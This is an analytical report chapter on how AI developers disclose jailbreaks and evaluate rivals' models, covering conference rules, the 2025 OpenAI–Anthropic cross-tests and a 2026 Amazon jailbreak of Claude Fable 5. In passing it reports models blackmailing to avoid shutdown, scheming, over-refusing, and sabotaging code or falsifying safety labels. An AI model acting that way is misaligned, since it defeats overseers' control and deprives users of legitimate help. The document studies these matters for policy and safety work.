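- An automatic grader judged all the answers. Two cooks from outside the team then judged 50 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and disagreed with it once.
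- The report gives the chatbot's version, its settings and the date of the test.
- It prints three answers chosen at random, including any refusals, with the ingredients and quantities blacked out.

The researchers can leave out the jailbreak, the ingredients, the quantities and the other 197 answers. If the questions were themselves dangerous, the researchers could instead list the subjects and the number of questions on each.

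Readers can also use the cooks' check to estimate how far off the 80% could be. If the grader is wrong about one answer in 50, and every mistake counts a failure as a success, the true success rate in the test is 78%. If it is wrong about one in ten, the rate could be as low as 70%.

A recipe can meet all the written criteria and still make terrible pancakes, so the cooks should try a few. Nobody can responsibly test instructions for a chemical weapon, so an expert can only read the answers. The researchers should then make a narrower claim, for example that the expert found 80% of the answers technically plausible.

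### Can readers trust what they cannot see?

Redaction makes it easier for authors to exaggerate. An employee who has attacked a rival's model could describe a bland answer as dangerous instructions, and readers couldn't tell because the answer is blacked out. A grader or an outside expert can check the withheld text, but the check is less convincing if the authors built or chose the checker themselves.

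Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 to sort answers into refusals and potentially harmful responses. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples. This is strong evidence that it applied the researchers' standard consistently, but it does not show whether an outsider would have drawn the line in the same place or how dangerous the harmful answers were.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0, using its own code and HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A researcher from outside Anthropic led the work, and the results broadly agreed with the main study. The authors called it an unofficial replication attempt. It is a better check than the grader alone, because the group did not write the requests and its separate code could have exposed errors in the original. However, the group's members were still co-authors of the paper.

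An outside expert is more convincing if someone other than the authors picks the sample, the sample includes failures, and the expert is free to publish a disagreement. The vendor can also check, as OpenAI did for the DeepMind researchers in 2024. A vendor has good reason to catch a competitor exaggerating, but also to call a real flaw trivial, so its word should not be the only check.

Publishing models' answers in full would not prevent exaggeration, because authors can pick the most alarming answer out of hundreds. Microsoft's screenshot shows that one model complied once. A random sample of answers that an outsider has read confidentially is better evidence of how well an attack works than a complete answer that the authors selected.

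### What conferences require

A company can publish on its own blog without outside approval, but research conferences review submissions. Several conferences now have rules on warning vendors, limiting harm and declaring interests.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, has the most specific rule on warnings. For its 2027 meeting, authors must tell vendors about a flaw by the date for answering reviewers' questions, unless the organisers grant an exception. The symposium strongly recommends telling vendors before submitting the paper, and authors who have not must explain why and describe their plan for doing so. Reviewers may treat a missing warning as grounds for rejection, and an ethics committee examines papers they flag.

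This rule sets a deadline for warning vendors but doesn't guarantee them a minimum time to fix the flaw. The symposium publishes papers soon after acceptance, so a vendor warned at the deadline may not have long. USENIX, which runs another leading security conference, lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper until the conference opens on 11 August 2027. The embargo could give vendors nearly seven more months for a paper from the first round of submissions, whose final version is due on 14 January.

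In 2026 USENIX required every final paper to include an ethics appendix analysing how the work affected different groups of people. For 2027 it only strongly encourages one. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds. The change will save some work on routine papers, but readers of a paper about a jailbreak may no longer find an explanation of why it was published.

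Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, authors who expose a flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. This works well when there is one owner, but an attack like Skeleton Key affects six vendors, whose procedures may set different dates or forbid the finder to talk to the other vendors. The advice also favours the vendor, which could write a procedure that never allows publication.

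USENIX has the most useful rule on what to print. Authors must explain how readers can get a paper's data and code, or why they cannot. USENIX accepts the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold material from the public, but asks authors to show it to reviewers in confidence if at all possible. A jailbreak paper could therefore print redacted outputs and give reviewers the originals. The 2026 MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, whose authors include AI developers' employees, already uses a similar arrangement, with auditors and trusted researchers in place of reviewers.

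Some of those reviewers may work for a rival. The IEEE symposium's organisers and reviewers include staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. USENIX excludes reviewers who share an employer with an author, but its organisers can overrule an author who tries to exclude someone only because they might be a competitor. This is reasonable because competitors are often the best judges of an attack, and reviewers must keep submissions confidential. But a developer's staff may still hesitate to upload a working jailbreak of their employer's model.

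The conferences also require authors to disclose competing interests. Authors at the IEEE symposium must declare financial and non-financial interests related to the work, and print the relevant financial ones in the final paper. For Skeleton Key, these would presumably have included Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the security products Microsoft was promoting. ICML, another machine learning conference, requires authors under its 2026 *Peer-review Ethics* rules to disclose conflicts, including work that evaluates or promotes a funder's product, and to print a brief statement if the paper is accepted.

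ICML shows these declarations to its senior organisers but not to the reviewers, because reviewing is anonymous. The security conferences also hide authors' names and employers, so a reviewer may assess an attack on one company's model without knowing that a competitor's staff wrote the paper. This protects authors from prejudice against their employer, but the reviewer may not think to ask why the employer's own model is missing from the results.

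## OpenAI and Anthropic staff on rivals' models, 2025

In July 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic posted on X that a competitor, xAI, had released Grok 4 without a safety report. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had agreed to run on each other's models.

### Grok 4 without a safety report

Developers usually release a major new model with a *system card*, a report on what the model can do, how they tested it and what dangers they found. xAI published none for Grok 4. Marks called this "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called the situation "completely irresponsible". xAI was already facing criticism because an earlier version of Grok had just praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

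Anyone could check the main complaint by looking for the system card, but Barak's other charges were harder to verify. He wrote that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that even DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes required a jailbreak. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible*, quotes these posts but mentions no tests by Barak. An anonymous tester published results in *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* and later added notes about filters that xAI had since installed.

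Marks also complained that Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. The examples he cited apparently came from other people. xAI publicly confirmed the behaviour, saying the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and searched for what Musk or the company might have said. xAI changed Grok's standing instructions and published the details.

xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that it was "false" to suggest that the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks had written that other developers at least "do something, anything" to assess safety and record their findings before release, and that "xAI does not". As an outsider, he could see that xAI had published no documentation, but he could not know that it had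 done no tests. Hendrycks's advisory role gives him an interest too, and without results his denial was as hard to check as Marks's accusation.

Marks measured xAI against "industry best practices", a standard that xAI's competitors had largely set. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI itself had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments. If Marks had held xAI to that promise instead, his criticism would have been much harder to dismiss as coming from a competitor.

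### Declaring an interest in a public post

Barak wrote that he "didn't want to post on Grok safety" because he worked at a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". Readers can take his employer into account, but they can't check his claim about his motives, which he may not have been able to judge perfectly himself. Marks made no similar declaration in the remarks that the two news reports quote, though both reporters identified him as an Anthropic researcher.

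Barak's hesitation also matters because few people outside the large developers know as much about testing a new model as those inside, nearly all of whom work for a competitor of xAI. If they all stayed silent to avoid looking biased, the public would lose some of its best-informed critics. A one-sentence declaration that they work for a competitor lets them speak.

Criticism of a rival's model should also cover how the critic's own employer performs on the same point. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing the system cards for them, but mentions no such delay at Anthropic. Marks acknowledged that OpenAI and Google "have issues". This was fair of him, but both companies are Anthropic's rivals, so the admission did not reflect badly on his employer. Barak praised the practice of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek by name. Neither news report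 quotes him on OpenAI's own delays, which would have been more relevant to admit.

An OpenAI employee who had not tested Grok might write: "I work for a competitor of xAI that has also published a safety report late. I haven't tested Grok 4 myself and am relying on published examples." Such a post would be less dramatic than Barak's but much easier to defend. The employee could also say whether OpenAI had approved it. Google DeepMind reportedly stopped a paper on ChatGPT to avoid seeming hostile, so readers might reasonably wonder whether a company had encouraged or merely tolerated criticism of a rival.

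Neither man needed to warn xAI privately about the missing report before posting, since attackers can't exploit a missing document. The claim about chemical weapons is closer to an ordinary disclosure, because saying publicly that a model gives dangerous advice without a jailbreak tells people where to get it. But Barak named only broad subjects, and the quoted posts include no requests or answers.

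xAI did later publish a risk management framework and its first model card, another name for a system card. The criticism may have helped, but xAI was already committed to more openness and other people were pressing it too. The documents did not satisfy everyone. According to ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the framework's main test for whether a model was safe from misalignment was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on one benchmark. By April 2026 xAI was reporting on misuse, loss of control and help with weapons and cyberattacks in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Demanding a safety report is a modest request, because a company can meet it with a poor one.

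### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

While Barak and Marks were posting about Grok, their employers were testing each other's products. Both companies published their results on 27 August 2025. The tests mostly examined *alignment*, whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, but also covered jailbreaks.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro, another OpenAI model, because it was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports". An API is the connection through which software developers use a model.

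OpenAI's staff accessed Claude through the public API, as any paying customer would, but both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters that check requests and answers. OpenAI did not list which ones. Turning some filters off shows more of what the model itself will do, because a test with them running may show only that the filters work. It also makes the results a less reliable guide to what an ordinary customer could have got out of the model.

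The table lists OpenAI's main results and the factors that could have distorted them. OpenAI itself identified most of these factors. In the fourth test, *scheming* means breaking a rule or promise to reach a goal, or lying about it afterwards.

| What OpenAI tested | Result | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the instructions of the business running the chatbot when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 | People had found the attacks by testing OpenAI's models |
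| Resisting jailbreaks, with 60 questions in about 20 variations each | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse | The automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers |
| Answering factual questions without web access | Claude refused as many as 70% of the questions; o3 answered far more and made more errors | The models may have been built to rely on web searches |
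| Scheming, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | Almost no difference between the two companies | OpenAI had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller models |
| Refusing to give a pupil the answer to a maths problem | Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off did very well, far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on | OpenAI's models did better with a feature that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left it out |

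Several of these distortions worked against OpenAI. Attacks tend to work best on the company's models they were developed on, so Claude had an advantage in the first and fourth tests. In the maths test, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 with the extra feature, but OpenAI left that score out of the comparison.

The jailbreak test is an exception, because the grader's mistakes made OpenAI's models look better. The grader often marked an answer as a failure when Claude had turned a harmful request into harmless advice instead of refusing bluntly. OpenAI's staff read many of these answers and concluded that such mistakes accounted for most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. An honest tester of a rival's product should check results this way, even though publishing only the raw scores would not have been lying. However, OpenAI began the point on jailbreaks in its summary by saying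 that Claude had "performed less well".

OpenAI also chose the questions to cover subjects that its own policies forbid, and Anthropic's policies may differ on some of them. One answer that OpenAI published as a failure by Claude was an account of historical racism that could have come from a school textbook. Even a fair test by a rival's staff can measure whether a model follows the tester's rules rather than its own developer's. If testers published which rule each answer broke, readers could separate real failures from differences in policy.

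OpenAI published several attack prompts and the models' complete answers. It chose fairly mild subjects and included embarrassing answers from its own models, such as o4-mini's explanation of how to fool a restaurant inspector. It did not report whether Anthropic had blocked the attacks that worked on Claude. This omission probably did little harm because the techniques were mostly well known, but it would matter a great deal if the attack were a new universal jailbreak.

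### Anthropic's findings about OpenAI

Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures it used. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model", according to a passage that VentureBeat quotes. In simulated conversations, these three OpenAI models gave detailed help with making drugs and biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks.

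According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an AI investigator carried out 50 investigations of each model, each lasting around 100 turns. Anthropic's researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand. All the models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down when a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong motive. In extreme cases, o3's caution led it to refuse inappropriately about 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

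According to the same summary, Anthropic admitted that it had relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, so its own model helped grade a competitor's. Anthropic also acknowledged that its test software did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. These are serious weaknesses, but o3, a reasoning model, still came out ahead of Opus 4. The software problem also can't easily explain the poor results of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which aren't reasoning models.

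Both companies warned against reading too much into the comparison. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. Both had built deliberately difficult, artificial situations, which show what a model might do but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the tests found no serious misalignment in any of the models but raised clear concerns.

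Each company published at least one result that favoured its rival. These results are more credible than praise from a partner would be, because neither company had an obvious reason to invent them. The unfavourable results need more checking, and outsiders can do some of it using the test materials that Anthropic released.

### What agreement gives the vendor

OpenAI discussed Anthropic's findings in its own report, so it had evidently seen them before publication. Anthropic probably saw OpenAI's findings early too, because the two companies published simultaneously. OpenAI did not say whether either company could ask the other to change or remove a finding, and there is no sign that either asked.

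A preview is normal in coordinated disclosure, but it also lets the vendor prepare a defence. OpenAI answered Anthropic's criticisms largely by describing improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched in early August and which was not part of the exercise. Readers learned about the older models' problems alongside OpenAI's assurance that a newer one was better, which Anthropic's tests could not confirm.

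The bigger danger is that the two companies will soften or withhold damaging findings about each other. Anthropic's findings on misuse don't look softened, but readers couldn't detect an agreement to omit the worst result about each company. To address this, the companies could publish the terms of their testing agreement before the tests begin. The terms could let the company whose model is tested correct errors and publish a reply, but leave the decision to publish the findings with the company that ran the tests. They could also require both companies to list every test they ran.

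### A vendor's power to shut rivals out

On 1 August, less than four weeks before the two reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while they prepared GPT-5. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's commercial terms at the time banned customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to develop competing products.

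OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on programming, writing and the handling of subjects such as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI described this as standard in the industry and called Anthropic's decision "disappointing", The American Bazaar reported. Anthropic promised to keep access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", which it also called standard practice. The companies therefore agreed that rivals may test each other's models for safety, but disagreed about whether that was all OpenAI had been doing.

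Evaluating the safety of a rival's model is hard to separate from learning how to improve a competing product. If OpenAI's staff found that Claude handles a conversation about self-harm better than ChatGPT does, they would have done both. Similarly, a developer that jailbreaks a rival's model can add the attack to the tests for its own. If a ban on building competing products covered all such learning, developers could hardly test their rivals' models at all.

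The vendor decides how to interpret its terms, at least at first, because it can see what testers send and can close their accounts without winning a lawsuit. A promise to allow safety evaluations helps, but testers can't rely on it much unless the vendor defines what counts as an evaluation and explains how to appeal.

When an engineer jailbreaks a rival's model at home, the vendor's terms on competing products also matter. An engineer who only finds the flaw and reports it to the vendor isn't building a competitor. But if the engineer first takes the jailbreak to work and colleagues use it to strengthen their own model, the vendor has a better argument that the private account was used for a competing product. This is another reason to tell the vendor first.

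Both companies said Anthropic's August decision to cut off OpenAI's access was unrelated to their joint tests, according to a summary with the same headline as Techzine's article, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The dates are consistent with this, because the testing took place in June and July. But if Anthropic had cut off access in June without an exception for safety work, OpenAI could not have finished its half of the tests.

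### Speed, access and unwilling vendors

Barak's and Marks's comments were in the news by 17 July, soon after Grok 4 came out. The joint tests took about two months, and the public saw the results about a month later. By then OpenAI had a newer flagship model than the ones tested. A parent deciding in July whether to let a teenager use Grok needed a warning that week, even if it was rough.

xAI does not seem to have dismissed the criticism as rivalry, though that is an easy defence against a competitor. Hendrycks disputed the facts, and xAI's statement dealt with Grok's behaviour. xAI may have avoided the rivalry defence because the main complaint was so easy to check. A claim based on secret tests by OpenAI's staff would have been much easier to dismiss, which suggests that employees making quick criticisms of rivals should stick to what readers can verify.

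Testing by agreement suits questions that need hundreds of attempts and the vendor's cooperation. It protects the testers' accounts and gives each side a chance to catch mistakes, but it works only when both companies want it. xAI, which had not published its own safety report, was unlikely to invite OpenAI to write one. A system that relied on invitations would miss the developers that most needed testing.

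A developer can also test its rivals' models extensively on its own. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic itself (Fortune, 2025). Such testing takes longer than posting on X but doesn't require a partner. However, the developer alone chooses the scenarios and writes up the results.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several later studies of other developers' models, including one from October 2025 that tested models from four companies with more than 300,000 queries. In July 2026 it added case studies in which models from multiple developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified safety labels. Up to that month, the blog listed no second exchange with OpenAI or any other rival. The 2025 exercise had evidently not become a regular event for the one Anthropic team whose work the blog covers,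 though a repeat may have appeared elsewhere.

OpenAI suggested in its report that government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could help standardise future tests. These bodies don't sell chatbots, and they could hold both companies to the same rules. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models. A competitor that doubts one of Anthropic's results can run similar tests itself, provided the model's vendor doesn't close the competitor's account.

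## Amazon researchers and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 2026

In 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to US officials. The next day the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, and it also sold, used and competed with Anthropic's models. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had risked little more than bad publicity when they tested each other's models in 2025.

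### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

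Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon said he brought up the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

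According to an Anthropic source, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Soon after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model. US export rules count giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

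The controls lasted until 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the method the Amazon researchers had used, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic had at most two days between Amazon's warning and Jassy's call. The company may have had only hours, since its published timeline omits when the warning arrived. Tavis Ormandy and Shane Jones each gave a vendor five days before going public, and the Google DeepMind team gave OpenAI 90 days. Telling a few officials in confidence helps attackers far less than posting on a public mailing list, but none of the vendors warned by Ormandy, Jones or the DeepMind team had to withdraw a product.

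### What Amazon stood to gain and lose

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon therefore had a strong reason to keep a damaging finding quiet.

Amazon's other interests are harder to quantify. It sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it loses business when a Claude model goes offline, but it might share the blame if a customer misused one. As a customer itself, Amazon was one of the 12 launch partners that received an earlier Mythos model in April to find flaws in their own software, and it probably lost the use of Mythos 5 because of the June order. Amazon also develops its own AI models, which look more attractive when a leading competitor becomes unavailable or seems unsafe.

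Amazon also sells to the government. In a statement to reporters, it described itself as a leading cloud provider with many public sector customers and said governments often seek its advice on security risks. The statement did not mention Amazon's investment in Anthropic or its own AI models. Officials surely knew about both, but a reader of the statement might take Amazon for a neutral adviser.

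The $13 billion makes it hard to believe that Amazon set out to damage Anthropic. Jassy may have thought the flaw was dangerous. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls, though they thought he almost certainly knew how badly Anthropic and the administration were getting on.

### What the two sides dispute

It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, a source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. In Herrera and Nolan's version, Jassy raised the matter himself. Both accounts could be right if officials had made a general request but did not expect an answer on that call. Amazon's motives deserve more scrutiny if it volunteered a damaging finding about a competitor than if it ran the test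 for the government, in which case it owed the government the result.

Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name them or report what they said. CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. The calls gave the government much better grounds for alarm than Amazon's report alone if each company had found a weakness independently, but added little if the companies had only heard about Amazon's finding. Any caller that sold a competing model also had something to gain.

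The sharpest disagreement is over whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An official told Axios the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. Sources on Anthropic's side said the company had heard nothing about a threat to national security before it was given the 90-minute deadline, and received no details with the deadline.

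These accounts conflict on when the talks began, but in both, Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. To an official who thought the model was dangerous, that argument would have sounded like a refusal. Anthropic could hardly have repaired the model in 90 minutes. It did not announce its new filter until 18 days later, so the only way to comply that Friday was to switch the model off.

Amazon's report may also have triggered the controls without being the main reason for them. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond those on a government-approved list, and officials suspected one of them of ties to China. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, although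 Sacks denied any connection. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of already using the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

### A breach or ordinary defence?

Anthropic based its case that the jailbreak was minor on a comparison with other models. It gave the same exploit task to eight models, five of its own and three from other developers, and reported that all of them could write the same demonstration as Fable 5. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". It had set its filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and said the Amazon finding fell within that margin.

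Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and was even more dismissive. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers worked with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. In her view, they made ordinary defensive requests and did not bypass anything.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She designed Microsoft's programme for handling flaws its staff find in other companies' products, and she co-wrote the international standards on disclosure. But Anthropic chose her, and she doesn't say in her post whether it paid her. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so readers could not compare her account with anyone else's. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security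 work, and had firm views on such controls before she saw the report. A reviewer whom Amazon and Anthropic had picked together would have been harder to dismiss. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", but that label has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The letter is good evidence that many in the profession expected the controls to harm defenders, but not of how severe the jailbreak was.

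According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the breach was real and unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Sacks called its finder a highly credible partner whom both Anthropic and the government trusted. One official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The public accounts of the officials' case contain no technical evidence, so outsiders can assess only its general claims.

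The dispute is partly about wording. Moussouris wrote of scripts that test whether a patch works, while Axios' sources spoke of "proofs of concept", programs that trigger a flaw. These are probably the same thing. Defenders need such programs to check a repair, but attackers can build on them. In its later account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classed finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, but said that it blocks the automatic writing of exploits. By those rules, the one demonstration was more serious than the rest of the report, and calling all of it routine somewhat understated its seriousness.

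The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the outputs in the report were harmless. Amazon took part in the review, and anyone with the report could repeat the test. But the comparison doesn't show what more the technique could have gotten the model to do. Testing a model on known and planted flaws can show whether its safeguards fail, but not whether it would then find a flaw that no other model can. The obvious next step was to try the technique on much harder problems, but Anthropic did not describe doing so.

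Other tests of the safeguards gave mixed results. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic itself reported this in the model's system card, and nobody imposed export controls in response. Anthropic also wrote that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests in July. Fable 5 had the new filter by then, so this result is weak evidence about the version that Amazon tested.

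### Four criteria for severity

On 30 June Anthropic announced the severity scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published a fuller version soon afterwards. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

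- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. It scores highest if it greatly speeds up the work of experts, and lower if an expert must sort good answers from bad.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
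- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total score determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for example if no fix is expected soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

CNAS had proposed four criteria of its own on 26 June. The table compares the two proposals and shows how each applies to the Amazon finding, based on what Anthropic and Moussouris wrote about it.

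| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Nothing new, if weaker models can do the same |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within and across subjects | On several flaws, for one kind of task |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion | Several steps by hand |
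| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Simple, and public after Moussouris's post |
| Does it last through long tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth | No sign that it did |

By Anthropic's account of the facts, the finding scores zero for capability gain and is therefore CJS-0. That result depends entirely on one criterion, which repeats the argument Anthropic had made to the White House. Anthropic has in effect helped to write a scale that gives its most damaging incident a very low rating. The criterion is still sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does them little good, and CNAS proposed much the same test. But someone other than the vendor should make the comparison. The officials who believed that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it above zero, and the other three criteria would then have counted.

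The Amazon technique's discoverability would have been hard to score in early June, because it arguably met the descriptions for both the lowest and highest scores. Under the draft, a technique scores zero if a trusted finder keeps it secret and gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public.

One developer's poor safeguards could also lower the score for jailbreaks of every other developer's models. FAR.AI jailbroke two models in its tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If attackers can easily get the same help from a jailbroken rival, a vendor can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds little. The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" among an attacker's existing tools but does not specify whether those include jailbroken models.

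CNAS's criterion of depth fills a gap because a jailbreak that lasts through a long task may let the model carry out much of an attack by itself, while one that works for a single answer leaves most of the work to the attacker. CNAS also wanted the government to grade jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models, and decide when to make it public. Anthropic's draft does not specify who makes the final decision on a jailbreak's level.

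### The scale since the summer

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed a scale. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match three in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helped found the Forum, and Amazon joined in 2024, so the Forum's proposal probably grew out of Anthropic's.

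Ferreira likens the Forum's scale to CVSS, the standard way of scoring the severity of software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looked for lessons from CVSS and two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. Those two exist because a severity score alone doesn't show how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, which EPSS estimates, or what to do about it, which SSVC helps a security team decide.

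Even if Anthropic and the government had agreed on a severity score in June, they would still have had to decide whether it justified withdrawing the model. Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has not named a level at which it would take a model offline.

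Researchers cannot look up the government's threshold either. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models but chose not to publish it. Someone who finds a jailbreak can therefore grade it by the industry's criteria and still not know how officials would react.

### Telling a government before a fix exists

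A government can protect people the vendor cannot reach. If a jailbreak helps criminals break into banks, officials can warn the banks without making the details public while the vendor works on a fix. Officials may also know from intelligence whether attackers are already using the jailbreak.

Public bodies can also put pressure on a reluctant vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers contest the severity of reports, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding. Jones spent three months trying to get Microsoft to change an image generator. Under export controls, Anthropic had a new filter ready in less than three weeks for a jailbreak it considered minor. OpenAI's disclosure policy already allows the company to go to public bodies.

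Sometimes no single vendor can fix the problem. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a few days later Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses and were working with the government. Many organisations have to replace that encryption, so it made sense to involve a government before telling the public. The Fable 5 case was different because Anthropic ran the model and could change its safeguards itself.

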